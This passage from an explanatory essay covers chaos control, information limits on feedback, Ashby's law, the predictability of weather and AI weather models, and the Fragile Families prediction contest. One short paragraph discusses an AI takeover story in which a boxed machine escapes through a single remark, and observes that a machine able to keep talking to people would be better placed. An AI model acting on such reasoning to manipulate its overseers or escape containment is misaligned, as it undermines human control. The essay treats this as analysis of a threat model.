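next e = −1.9e − 3.9e².

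While e is small, the last term hardly matters, so each step multiplies the error by 1.9 and moves the state to the other side of the fixed point. A state that starts 0.001 too high is 0.0019 too low after one step, 0.025 too low after five, and 0.36 too low after nine. By then x is about 0.39, and the error is as large as the system's ordinary swings.

Now suppose that the controller can change r by a small amount δ for one step. This adds δx(1 − x), or about 0.19δ, to the next state. To cancel the drift of −1.9e, the controller needs

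0.19δ = 1.9e, so δ ≈ 10e.

For an error of 0.001, it raises r by 0.01:

3.91 × 0.7446 × 0.2554 ≈ 0.7436.

The state lands back on the fixed point, to within a few millionths. Without the adjustment, it would have landed at 0.7417.

No instrument measures x exactly. If a measurement is wrong by 0.0005, the correction is slightly wrong too, and the next state misses the fixed point by about 1.9 × 0.0005, or just under 0.001. The controller then measures again, so this error does not build up. The table compares two ways to keep the state within 0.001 of the fixed point.

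| Number of steps | Largest starting error if the agent sets the state once and leaves it | Largest error in each measurement if the agent keeps correcting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000016 | 0.0005 |
| 50 | about 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.0005 |
| 100 | about 10⁻³¹ | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻²⁸² | 0.0005 |

An agent that keeps correcting needs to predict only one step ahead, however long it wants to hold the state in place. It does need to know where the fixed point is, how fast errors grow near it and how the system responds to an adjustment. Ott and colleagues showed that a controller can estimate all of this from recorded measurements, without knowing the system's equations. Later in 1990, experimenters used the method to hold a physical system on either of two repeating motions and to switch between them at will.

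The smaller the adjustments a controller can make, the longer it must wait for the system to come close enough to its target. If the controller can change r by at most 0.01, it can correct errors only up to about 0.001. A state that spent equal time in every part of its range would come that close to the fixed point only about once in 440 steps. Ott and colleagues derived a formula for the average wait in systems with two variables. For their main test case, it implies that reducing the largest allowed adjustment by a factor of ten makes the wait about 15 times longer. Random noise can also push the system away from its target, and the controller then has to wait for it to return.

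Chaos can even help the controller. A system with one stable repeating motion stays close to it unless the controller makes a large change, while a chaotic system has many motions the controller can choose from. Ott and colleagues speculated that brains might need chaos for this kind of flexibility.

*Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990) describes another use of the same sensitivity, bringing a system to a target quickly with a small, well-chosen push. If differences double at every step, a push of one millionth of the system's range can grow to fill that range in about 20 steps. The method worked despite slight noise and small errors in the model. But a controller that pushes only once has to predict all 20 steps, so its measurement error must be much smaller than the push.

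A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argued that if the flap of a butterfly's wing could cause a hurricane, it could also prevent one somewhere else. An agent that can recognise the states where small differences decide the outcome can concentrate on avoiding them, as good pinball players do. In the atmosphere, though, it would have to find these states among countless other disturbances of the same size.

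### How much a controller has to measure

Feedback replaces a long forecast with a steady supply of measurements. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved how much information those measurements must provide. They describe control as reducing a system's entropy, which means narrowing the range of states it might be in. An open-loop controller acts without observing the system, and a closed-loop controller observes it first. Their bound for a single action is

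ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

The left side is how much the closed-loop controller reduces the entropy. ΔH_open is the largest reduction any action could achieve without a measurement, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller C. Each bit of information the controller gathers can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

A longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proves the bound by treating a closed-loop controller as an open-loop controller that has used a measurement to narrow down the possible states before acting. The measurement leaves an entropy of H(X) − I(X; C) on average. The action can then remove at most ΔH_open more, which gives the bound.

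Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller cannot see the switch, neither choice makes its final position any more certain, so ΔH_open is zero. If it can see the switch, it gains one bit of information and can make sure the switch ends up off. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it gains 0.53 bits, and the switch ends up on 10% of the time. The entropy of the switch's position then falls by 0.53 bits, the most the bound allows.

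Some actions reduce uncertainty without measurement. A brake stops a wheel whatever its speed, and shaking the pivot of a double pendulum fast enough can hold the pendulum upright. In these cases ΔH_open is positive, and the controller may not need any information about the state.

In a chaotic system where every available action lets errors grow, ΔH_open is negative. Near the fixed point of the logistic map with r = 3.9, each step spreads the possible states 1.9-fold, which adds log₂ 1.9, or 0.93 bits, of entropy. The controller must gather at least that much information per step to keep the state from spreading further, or about 930 bits over 1,000 steps. An agent that sets the state once and leaves it needs the same 930 bits at the start, or about 279 extra decimal places of precision. Feedback requires the same total information but lets the agent collect it a little at a time with ordinary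 instruments.

Touchette and Lloyd also tested the bound on simulated logistic maps. Their controller quickly brought about 10,000 different trajectories into a small interval around the target. One set of sensors reported only which of many small intervals the state was in. They calculated that the controlled states had to spread over at least 1.2 to 1.7 times the width of a sensor interval, depending on the target, and the controller came close to this limit. With a randomly noisy sensor, it fell noticeably short of the best performance the bound allowed.

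Other researchers have extended the approach. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes similar results for repeated feedback, as well as limits on how steady living cells can keep the number of molecules inside them. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) adapts the theory to chaotic systems with many variables and uses it to reduce the drag of turbulent flow along a wall, which does not require forecasting where each eddy will be.

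### The tortoise and the fencer

The bound limits how narrowly an agent can confine a system, but many goals do not require much confinement. The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby discussed two examples in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A tortoise's shell protects it from bites and blows without the tortoise knowing which is coming, while a fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and choose the right parry for each thrust. Both succeed if they do not bleed, however unpredictable the attack.

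Ashby analysed the fencer's problem as a game. The environment picks one of nine disturbances, the agent sees it and picks one of three responses, and a table gives the outcome. Suppose that for any fixed response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome for only one disturbance, so three responses can produce it for at most three disturbances. Nine disturbances must therefore lead to at least three different outcomes, whatever strategy the agent uses.

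Ashby called the general rule the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of possibilities, usually measured as a logarithm. In the version given by Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, the variety of outcomes V(E) satisfies

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(D) is the variety of disturbances, V(R) is the variety of responses, and K is the variety that passive protection such as a shell absorbs. Principia Cybernetica gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements. These two actions are usually enough for it to find food and avoid poison in a complicated environment, because wandering at random tends to bring it to a better place eventually.

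Ashby also concluded that an agent cannot regulate more than its channels of information allow. In one of the book's exercises, an insect faces ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any second. It needs 10 bits a second to tell which are present, well within the 2,000 its optic nerve can carry. In another, a general faces ten divisions, and the manoeuvres of each have a variety of a million bits a day. The general's signallers can deliver only 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the ten million total, so the general cannot counter every manoeuvre.

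A general who only wants to hold a bridge can ignore most of what a rival army's ten divisions do. An agent needs information only about the differences in its environment that affect its goal, and these can be a tiny part of the environment's complexity. Ashby's law therefore implies that an agent with an ambitious goal, such as controlling everything a rival army does, needs far more information than one with a modest goal, but it does not show that every agent simpler than its environment will fail.

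### Delays, lost contact and rivals

An agent also has to act in time. Ashby's mouse escapes because it reacts to the sight of the cat, before the claws reach it. In the logistic map, each step of delay between measurement and correction multiplies the remaining error by 1.9. If measurements are accurate to 0.0001, an immediate correction leaves an error of about 0.0002, a five-step delay leaves 0.005, and a ten-step delay leaves 0.12, which is too large to control. An agent that relies on feedback therefore still has to predict at least as far ahead as its own reaction time.

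Feedback also stops working when the agent loses contact with its environment. When Touchette and Lloyd switched off their controller after 100 steps, the chaotic motion returned at once. The boxed machine in the takeover story AI Impacts describes has the same problem, because it cannot see what happens after its one remark or correct the result. The success of feedback elsewhere therefore does not make its plan any more plausible. A machine that could keep talking to people and watching how they responded would be in a much stronger position.

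Other agents can work against a controller, and instability helps them. Suppose a controller holds the logistic map near its fixed point by changing r by up to 0.01 at each step, while a rival who wants to drive the state away can also change r after seeing the controller's move. If the rival's limit is 0.005, its strongest push moves the state by about 0.00095. Undoing that takes a change in r of about 0.0095 at the next step, which is just within the controller's limit. If the rival's limit is 0.006, undoing the push takes about 0.011, which is slightly more than the controller can do. The leftover error then grows, and the rival eventually drives the state away, even though its limit is little more than half the controller's.

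To do this, the rival has to know which way to push. A rival without that information can still protect itself by choosing some of its moves at random, since no earlier measurement gives any information about the outcome of a truly random choice. Once the controller sees the move, it can undo the effect only if it is fast and strong enough.

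## Weather: how close forecasts are to the ceiling

Nobody can stabilize the weather the way a controller can stabilize the logistic map, so forecasters must rely on prediction. They issue forecasts every day and soon learn how accurate each one was, which gives them unusually good evidence about how much accuracy is possible. The usual estimate is that day-to-day weather becomes unpredictable after about two weeks. AI models trained on past weather have reopened the question of whether that limit is real.

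### Where the two weeks came from

The two-week limit goes back to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, though many people credit it to Lorenz's 1969 argument about eddies. Small errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere, and the group extrapolated from this to a limit of about two weeks. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, a 2024 history, calls the limit a hypothesis and compares it to Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

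With a five-day doubling time, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks (2^(14/5) ≈ 7). The estimate therefore works only if starting errors are about a seventh of the size that makes a forecast useless. In modern models, errors as large as those in today's forecasts double in about a day, but today's forecasts also start from smaller errors. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, collect several later estimates, which are the first three in the table. The last comes from Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*

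| Method | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Cut the starting error of current forecasts to a tenth | About 15 days in the mid-latitudes |
| Compare nearly identical runs of models detailed enough to simulate storms | 17 days in the mid-latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| Combine many forecasts from slightly different starting states | Up to about 23 days |
| Shrink the differences between starting states until shrinking them further no longer helps | 12–13 days |

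The figures differ partly because the researchers define the end of the forecast range differently. Selz and Craig end it when the squared wind differences between forecasts reach a quarter of their eventual level, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. Combining many forecasts gives a longer range because their random errors partly cancel.

### From one storm to the whole planet

Lorenz's 1969 model had eddies of many sizes but no clouds. Selz and Craig describe how errors spread in three stages in simulations that include clouds and the Earth's rotation. First, tiny errors grow extremely fast inside storms, where moist air rises and releases heat as its water vapour condenses. Within 6 to 12 hours, the forecast's clouds are in completely the wrong places. Waves in the air and winds flowing out of the storm tops then carry the errors outwards, and the Earth's rotation turns them into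 errors in the larger-scale winds. Finally, these errors keep growing until, after about two weeks, even the planet-wide pattern is wrong.

In Selz and Craig's most detailed simulation, which had a grid spacing of 2.5 km, the squared wind differences between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. After about two days, they were doubling only once a day.

Errors in real forecasts skip the storm stage because they start out big enough to grow directly in the large-scale weather. In an earlier study, Selz and colleagues estimated that the fast growth from small scales would dominate only after starting errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. Cutting the errors that far should extend forecasts by at least three days, but each further halving would add less than the one before. Sidik (2023) reports in *AI meets its match* that measurement error, not the butterfly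 effect, currently limits weather forecasts.

### How far ahead forecasts reach now

Forecasters often measure skill with the anomaly correlation. They subtract the seasonal average from both the forecast map and the map of what happened, then calculate how closely the two sets of departures match. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one unrelated to the weather scores 0 on average. Forecasters usually test maps of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, about 5.5 km up, because these maps capture the large-scale pattern that steers storms. They commonly consider a forecast useful until its correlation falls to 0.6.

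*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by this measure, forecasts from Huawei's AI model Pangu-Weather stay useful for 9.3 days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) tracks its own progress with a stricter cut-off of 0.8.

Correlation is a fairer test than squared error for comparing AI and physics models, because training an AI model to minimise squared error encourages it to smooth its forecasts, which lowers the error without adding any information. If a forecast varies as much as the weather does and has correlation r with it, its average squared error is 2(1 − r) times the weather's variance. When r is 0.5, the error equals the variance, so the forecast does no better than the seasonal average. Smoothing the forecast by multiplying every predicted departure from that average by r lowers the error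 to 1 − r² times the variance. When r is 0.6, this cuts the error from 0.8 to 0.64 times the variance.

ECMWF runs a physics model, the IFS, and an AI model, the AIFS, and put the latest versions of both into daily use on 12 May (ECMWF, 2026). *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI models can forecast the large-scale pattern about a third of a day further ahead than the IFS with the same accuracy. This is roughly the IFS's lead over the physics models of other weather centres. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that the AIFS's errors are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the IFS at lead times of up to two weeks. For rainfall, the AIFS can forecast half a day to a day further ahead with the same accuracy.

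Haiden (2026) reports in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* that the IFS's error in five-day forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km up has fallen by 40% since 1985, and that the AIFS's error is another 10% lower. At the average pace of those 40 years, the IFS would have needed about eight years to improve that much.

The AIFS starts from the same estimate of the current weather as the IFS but forecasts more accurately, so the physics model was below the ceiling for the measurements it already had. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) gives further evidence. It describes a version of the IFS that is continually pulled towards the AIFS's large-scale forecast. This version gained 12 to 18 hours of skill outside the tropics and up to about a day and a half within them. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining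 physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) applies the method to a whole set of forecasts, where most of the gain came from reducing large-scale errors.

Part of the AI models' lead comes from avoiding consistent errors that forecasters can also correct afterwards. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compares wind forecasts before and after statistical correction. Before correction, the AI forecasts were better than the physics forecasts in the tropics and most of the northern hemisphere. After correction, the two differed much less, and the physics forecasts were better wherever a significant difference remained.

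### Beyond two weeks

More than two weeks ahead, forecasters try to predict averages over a week or more instead of the weather on a given day. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) cites a measure called the forecast-skill horizon, the lead time at which a set of forecasts stops being significantly better than long-run averages. For large-scale patterns, this horizon is two to three weeks for daily values at single points and three to four weeks for averages over longer periods and wider areas. Beating a long-run average is much easier than reaching a correlation of 0.6, and the paper's AI model kept a small advantage over long-run averages for 30 to 40 days when predicting daily rain and wind, and for 50 to 60 days when predicting weekly average wind.

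*S2S-JEPA* (2026) attributes the remaining forecast skill to a few slow, large-scale patterns. Daily details can no longer be predicted, but slow influences such as ocean temperature still make some kinds of weather more likely than others.

Forecasts several weeks ahead have improved slowly. Haiden reports that ECMWF's forecasts of extreme temperatures have some skill up to the fifth week but have shown no clear improvement since 2020. Haiden and Chevallier report that the improvement in IFS forecasts for weeks three and four is only marginally significant.

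AI has helped less here too. In *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026), an Australian physics-based system did better in weeks three and four than AI models designed for shorter forecasts. It averaged many forecasts and simulated the ocean, both of which probably helped. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) tests an AI model built for this range. The model roughly matched the IFS on most measures in the northern hemisphere.

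If systems built in different ways reach similar skill, they may all be close to the ceiling, or the AI models may have too little data. These models mostly learn from about 40 years of records, which contain few independent examples of patterns that last for weeks. Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Distillation*, tested the second explanation by using one AI model to generate about 15,000 usable years of simulated weather, then training another on it to predict several weeks ahead in a single step. After further training on real weather, the new model was about as skilful as ECMWF's physics system, and better than a version trained on real weather alone. This suggests that a lack of data was limiting the AI models, though it does not show that anyone can do much better than the physics system.

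### Starting states fitted with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim posed the most direct challenge to the two-week limit by searching for starting states that would have produced much better forecasts. They used a version of GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, with grid points one degree apart (about 110 km at the equator).

Each search began with the starting state in ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations. GraphCast made a forecast, and the researchers compared it with what happened next. They calculated how a small change to each starting value would have affected the error, adjusted all the values slightly to reduce it, and repeated the process. They first fitted the forecast to two days of weather, then extended the period to 14 days in three-day steps.

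They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The fitted starting states reduced the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, with reductions ranging from 77% to 91%.

For 61 of the dates, the researchers used more precise arithmetic and fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather. The correlation for the large-scale pattern stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and some skill lasted to 33 days. Most of the forecasts varied about as much as real weather, so smoothing did not explain the result. The method also worked on 12 cases from a different reconstruction of past weather.

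Some of the changes look like real corrections. They were about as large as the usual errors in starting states. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5. But adding the average change to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, so almost all of the improvement came from changes specific to each date. These changes had little resemblance to each other when the dates were more than a day or two apart.

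Nobody could have known those changes when the forecast began, because the search used the weather that the forecast was supposed to predict. Similarly, someone who had filmed 12 bounces of a pinball could work out where it started far more precisely than any camera could have measured at the launch. A forecast that uses later information can therefore exceed the ceiling for the measurements available at the start. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they cannot find such starting states before a forecast begins.

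Hindsight also helps explain why the forecasts fitted to 14 days stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30. Fitting kept them close to the real weather until day 14. Their errors then grew about as fast as those of an ordinary forecast in its early days, as if a new forecast had started on day 14 from a fairly accurate state.

### Better starting states or a better fit to one model?

A starting state fitted with hindsight can improve a forecast without being closer to the real atmosphere, because the search can find a wrong starting state whose effects cancel GraphCast's own errors. The change needed might be small, as in the earlier example of steering a chaotic system with one well-chosen push.

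Vonich and Hakim checked for this by running Pangu-Weather from the same 732 starting states. If the states were simply more accurate, they should improve a second model's forecasts too. The average reduction in Pangu-Weather's squared error peaked at 21% for forecasts four days ahead, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same range. Some individual forecasts got worse. The test may understate how much more accurate the states were, because Pangu-Weather uses only one of GraphCast's two starting times, has no input for vertical air motion and runs on a finer grid. Even so, most of the improvement seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

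In November, Vonich and Hakim (2026) reported in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* that they had fitted the model instead of the starting state. They gave GraphCast a separate correction for each of 36 starting dates in 2017.

| What the researchers fitted | Reduction in GraphCast's error over ten days |
|---|---|
| The starting state | 79% |
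| The model | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| The model, with a separate correction for each day | 87% |

The starting state contained 10.8 million adjustable values, but when the researchers fitted the model, a correction with only 1,536 reduced the error at ten days by 71%. We therefore cannot tell from a large improvement made with hindsight whether the original problem was the starting state or the model.

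The researchers then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The new starting states reduced the average error by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather, compared with 79% and 14% without this requirement. When the researchers also applied the matching correction to GraphCast, its error fell by 75%, so the correction accounted for most of the improvement that the requirement had removed.

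The 21% is probably closer to the gain from a more accurate starting state, but it is not an independent estimate, because the procedure kept only changes that helped Pangu-Weather. The two models could also share errors, since both were trained on ERA5.

In their June paper, Vonich and Hakim argued that the most natural explanation for the long forecasts was that the real atmosphere is at least that predictable at large scales, because the forecasts matched real weather rather than another run of the same model. By November they were less certain, and wrote that they could not tell where meaningful correction ended and overfitting began. Their results still show that GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month from a single starting state, but they don't show that the atmosphere is predictable for that long.

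### AI models without the butterfly effect

GraphCast may also be poorly suited to measuring the limit. If an AI model leaves out the process that limits real forecasts, it will make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Selz and Craig tested six AI models for this omission, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and compared them with the German physics model ICON.

They ran five forecasts with each model from 26 June 2021, when there were strong storms over North America. The starting states differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. Selz and Craig looked for six signs of the butterfly effect:

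- tiny differences grow very fast at first
- they grow mainly where it is raining
- their pattern is unlike that of the large errors in ordinary forecasts
- they begin at the smallest scales
- they spread mainly through air flowing outwards or inwards, not through rotating winds
- beyond some point, more accurate starting states stop extending the forecast

ICON showed all six, even with a grid as coarse as 80 km. None of the AI models did so in a physically consistent way. In Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's much larger Aurora, tiny differences grew as slowly as large ones. If these models were right, forecasters could extend the range of their forecasts indefinitely by making starting states more accurate.

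GraphCast and three other models did show faster growth, but numerical noise caused it. The differences were spread fairly evenly over the map, not concentrated where it was raining. For two models, the fast growth disappeared when the researchers ran them on an ordinary processor, which rounds numbers less coarsely than a graphics chip. GraphCast's apparent limit moved from about 15 days to about 17. Vonich and Hakim also needed more precise arithmetic to fit forecasts beyond 14 days.

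These results weaken the case for a month-long limit but do not prove that ICON's limit of 12 to 13 days is right. ICON is also a simulation, and no one has measured the atmosphere accurately enough to observe how a tiny error grows. Selz and Craig trust the physics models more on this question because those models behave consistently across all six tests, while the AI models disagree with one another.

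The missing effect does little harm to everyday forecasts, because their starting errors are about a thousand times larger than the differences in the test, and the AI models handled errors of that size realistically. Selz and Craig think the effect could still matter in rare situations, such as when a tropical cyclone moves into the mid-latitudes and disrupts the weather downstream.

### Why leaving out detail helps

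According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, AI weather models lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small and fast motions, such as individual clouds, and this omission also helps make them accurate. A model can learn from such coarse data how clouds usually affect the large-scale weather without simulating each cloud, so errors in the clouds cannot grow and spoil its forecast.

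The researchers tested this on Lorenz 96, a simplified system in which eight slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small-scale motion. They trained AI models of identical design on different amounts of detail. Some learned from the slow variables alone and others from both kinds, using time steps one, five or ten times as long as the original simulation's.

The least detailed models resembled real AI weather models. They predicted the slow variables well, and tiny differences grew at a steady rate whatever their size. In the most detailed models, tiny differences grew explosively, as in the original system, and the forecast error was about seven times as large. Errors in the slow variables grew about eight times faster in the original system than in the least detailed model.

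Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained models to predict the past from the present. Running the equations of weather backwards should fail almost at once, because friction in reverse amplifies small errors instead of damping them. An AI model trained on ERA5 still predicted past weather usefully for 6.5 days, and future weather for 9.1 days. In Lorenz 96, models lost this ability when the training data contained all the detail.

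Pangu-Weather allowed a similar comparison with real weather, because Huawei trained four versions with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour version's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the one-hour version. Tiny initial differences also grew much faster in the one-hour version, starting at the smallest scales and spreading to larger ones.

Extra detail is probably not the only reason the shorter steps do harm. A ten-day forecast takes 240 steps with the one-hour version and ten with the 24-hour version, so the model's own mistakes have more chances to build up with the one-hour version. Huawei intended the short-step versions only to fill the gaps between longer steps. In Lorenz 96, models trained on the slow variables alone mostly kept their usual behaviour even with the shortest step, which suggests that the number of steps was not the main cause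 there, but there is no equivalent check for Pangu-Weather. The researchers do not claim that the one-hour version reproduces the real butterfly effect, and they found that it produced small-scale variation that ERA5 barely contains.

Selz and Craig have a related explanation for the missing butterfly effect. The weather maps used for training contain errors about a thousand times larger than the differences in their test, so no model could learn from them how such small differences grow. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the effect was also missing in AI models trained on a simulated atmosphere, whose data had no measurement errors. This suggests that the missing detail is the more general cause.

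Leaving out detail does not raise the ceiling, because an ideal predictor could ignore any detail that did not help. When a real model does worse with more detail, it falls further below the ceiling, because it cannot predict the detail accurately and its errors spread. Coarse-graining is therefore a good strategy for a learner with limited data and computing power. It also explains how about 40 years of records can be enough, even though forecasting by finding close matches in past weather was earlier estimated to need about 10³⁰ years of them.

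### Unprecedented weather

Average scores mostly reflect ordinary weather, so a model can score well and still fail to forecast a rare disaster. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite studies in which AI models failed to forecast "gray swans", extremes stronger than anything in their training data. The models did better when they could learn from similar events in other parts of the world. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' lack of small-scale detail may be part of the problem, but have not tested this.

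Tropical cyclones show a milder version of this weakness. The AIFS predicts their tracks much better than the IFS does, but Haiden and Chevallier report that it generally predicts their strength less accurately because it makes them too weak.

AI models can also do worse when their inputs change. Clare, Hahner and colleagues describe an example in *Implementation of AIFS v2*. In 2026, ECMWF changed how it estimates the current weather. When the older version of its AI model, AIFS, started from the new estimates, its errors in surface temperature rose by up to 20%, even though the atmosphere was no less predictable. ECMWF largely fixed the problem by training the new version on examples of the new estimates.

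### Runs that last for years

An AI model can keep producing weather maps long after they stop predicting the weather. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models for two simulated years from 1 January 2021, feeding each model's output back in as its next input. They recorded when values began to grow without limit, which they call blowing up, and when the large-scale pattern stopped following the seasons. The table gives their results for surface temperature.

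| Model | Days until it blew up | Days until it lost the seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Did not | Did not |
| SFNO | Did not | Did not |
| DLESyM | Did not | Did not |
| Pangu-Weather | Did not | 181 |
| FuXi | 431 | 185 |
| GraphCast | 360 | 228 |
| GenCast | 76 | 96 |
| AIFS | 41 | 599 |
| FourCastNet | 8 | 60 |

A model can become unstable in one small area while its large-scale pattern still follows the seasons, which explains the AIFS's results. Pangu-Weather probably failed to follow the seasons because it has no input for the date.

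The models that ran for two years without failing did not retain information about their starting conditions. Aurora removed random noise from its inputs and could turn a picture of a cat into realistic weather. When the researchers gave it the weather of 1 January labelled 1 June, its forecast moved to summer conditions within days. Five runs that started from random noise each produced different weather, and the researchers found no sign that the model was replaying its training data.

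These runs are realistic in the way a random sample of June weather is. They can help estimate how often something happens. Martin and colleagues used DLESyM to generate their training data. But the runs don't predict the weather on a particular day a year ahead, so they are not evidence that the two-week limit is wrong.

### How much headroom is left

Forecasts can still improve with today's measurements. The AI models' lead of a third of a day on the large-scale pattern and the hybrid system's gain of up to a day and a half in the tropics both came without new observations, but we can't tell from either where the ceiling is. Forecasts of rare extremes can probably improve more than the average scores suggest. Gains for weeks three to six have been small so far.

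Better measurements would raise the ceiling. Pangu-Weather's forecasts are useful for 9.3 days. One physics-based estimate is that mid-latitude forecasts could reach about 15 days if errors in the starting conditions fell to a tenth of their present size. That would add five or six days, though the two figures come from different tests. If the physics models are right, even perfect instruments would add little beyond that for daily weather. Vonich and Hakim's results leave open a much later limit, but their follow-up weakens the evidence for one.

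The clearest test would be to find better starting states using only observations made before the forecast begins. If forecasts from those states stayed useful for well over two weeks, the traditional limit would be wrong. Researchers could also run the fitted starting states in physics models and compare the states with observations not used in the fitting. Vonich and Hakim suggest fitting one starting state to two AI models at once, which would make the state less able to compensate for one model's errors.

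The physics models predict that reducing errors in the starting state will extend forecasts at a steady rate until those errors are about a tenth of their present size, after which further reductions will add less and less. Today's starting errors are still too large for real forecasts to show whether the gains level off, so testing the models' limit directly will take longer.

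## Whether human lives are unpredictable or only poorly measured

Estimates of how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather come from equations that physicists trust. Nobody has such equations for a human life, so researchers must try to predict lives and then work out why their predictions failed. They may fail because chance decides a great deal, but also because the researchers did not record what mattered or had too few cases to learn from.

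### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known attempt used a long-running survey of families who had a child in a large US city around 2000, many of them with unmarried parents. Interviewers spoke to the parents at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9. In later rounds they also questioned teachers and the children, and tested the children at home. In 2017 the organisers held a contest to predict new data they had collected at age 15, which outside researchers had not yet seen. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe the contest in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*.

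Contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. For half the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household had faced eviction, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the main caregiver had taken part in job training. They had to predict these outcomes for the other families. This was easier than a real forecast, because a forecaster working when the children were 9 would have had no age-15 outcomes to learn from.

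The organisers scored the 160 valid entries by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for predicting perfectly. The best entries scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four inputs did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. Its inputs were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age 9.

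A low R² can hide a useful prediction when the event is rare. About 6% of the families in the training data faced eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*. Suppose a model picked out a tenth of the families, and that group had a 22% risk of eviction while the rest had a 4% risk. A housing charity would want to know which families were in the high-risk group, but the model's R² would be only about 0.05.

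The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the actual outcomes, and combining entries improved accuracy only slightly. All the teams predicted many families well and the same few badly, so the size of an error depended much more on the family than on the method.

That pattern appears whenever all the predictions stay close to the average, so it does not show that some families are inherently unpredictable. If every team gives every family a 6% chance of eviction, every team's squared error is 0.004 for a family that avoids eviction and 0.88 for one that does not. The similarity of the entries is better evidence that another algorithm would not have predicted much more accurately from the same data.

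### What the surveys missed

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families to find out why the predictions failed. They concentrated on children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best entry had predicted, but included some whose grades it had predicted well. The main interviewer did not know which group each child was in.

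The expected squared error is the sum of irreducible error, which comes from differences between children who look identical in the data, and learning error, which a better algorithm could remove.

Some irreducible error came from events after age 9. Bella (names are pseudonyms) had a happy childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school, usually from the dining room, supervised by a parent. In the term the survey asked about, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His grades averaged 1.75, compared with a predicted 3.15, and recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

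In other cases, the information existed by age 9 but the survey didn't record it. When Lola was young and her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents gave her an address that got her into a better school. Her grades averaged 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. Hennessey answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In the interview, she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her grades averaged 1.25, well below the predicted 2.71.

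Learning error arises because thousands of variables can combine in far more ways than data on a few thousand families can cover. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would still have to estimate 500,500 numbers from data on 2,121 children. Recording more about each child's life, including people such as Lola's neighbour, would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error. Adding more children to the study would reduce only the learning error.

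The interviews show how predictions can go wrong, but not how much each cause contributes. It is also easy to find a plausible reason for a child's bad grades after the fact. Other children lost a parent and kept their grades up, so an algorithm given data about the death might have improved its prediction for Bella only slightly.

### Irreducible with which data?

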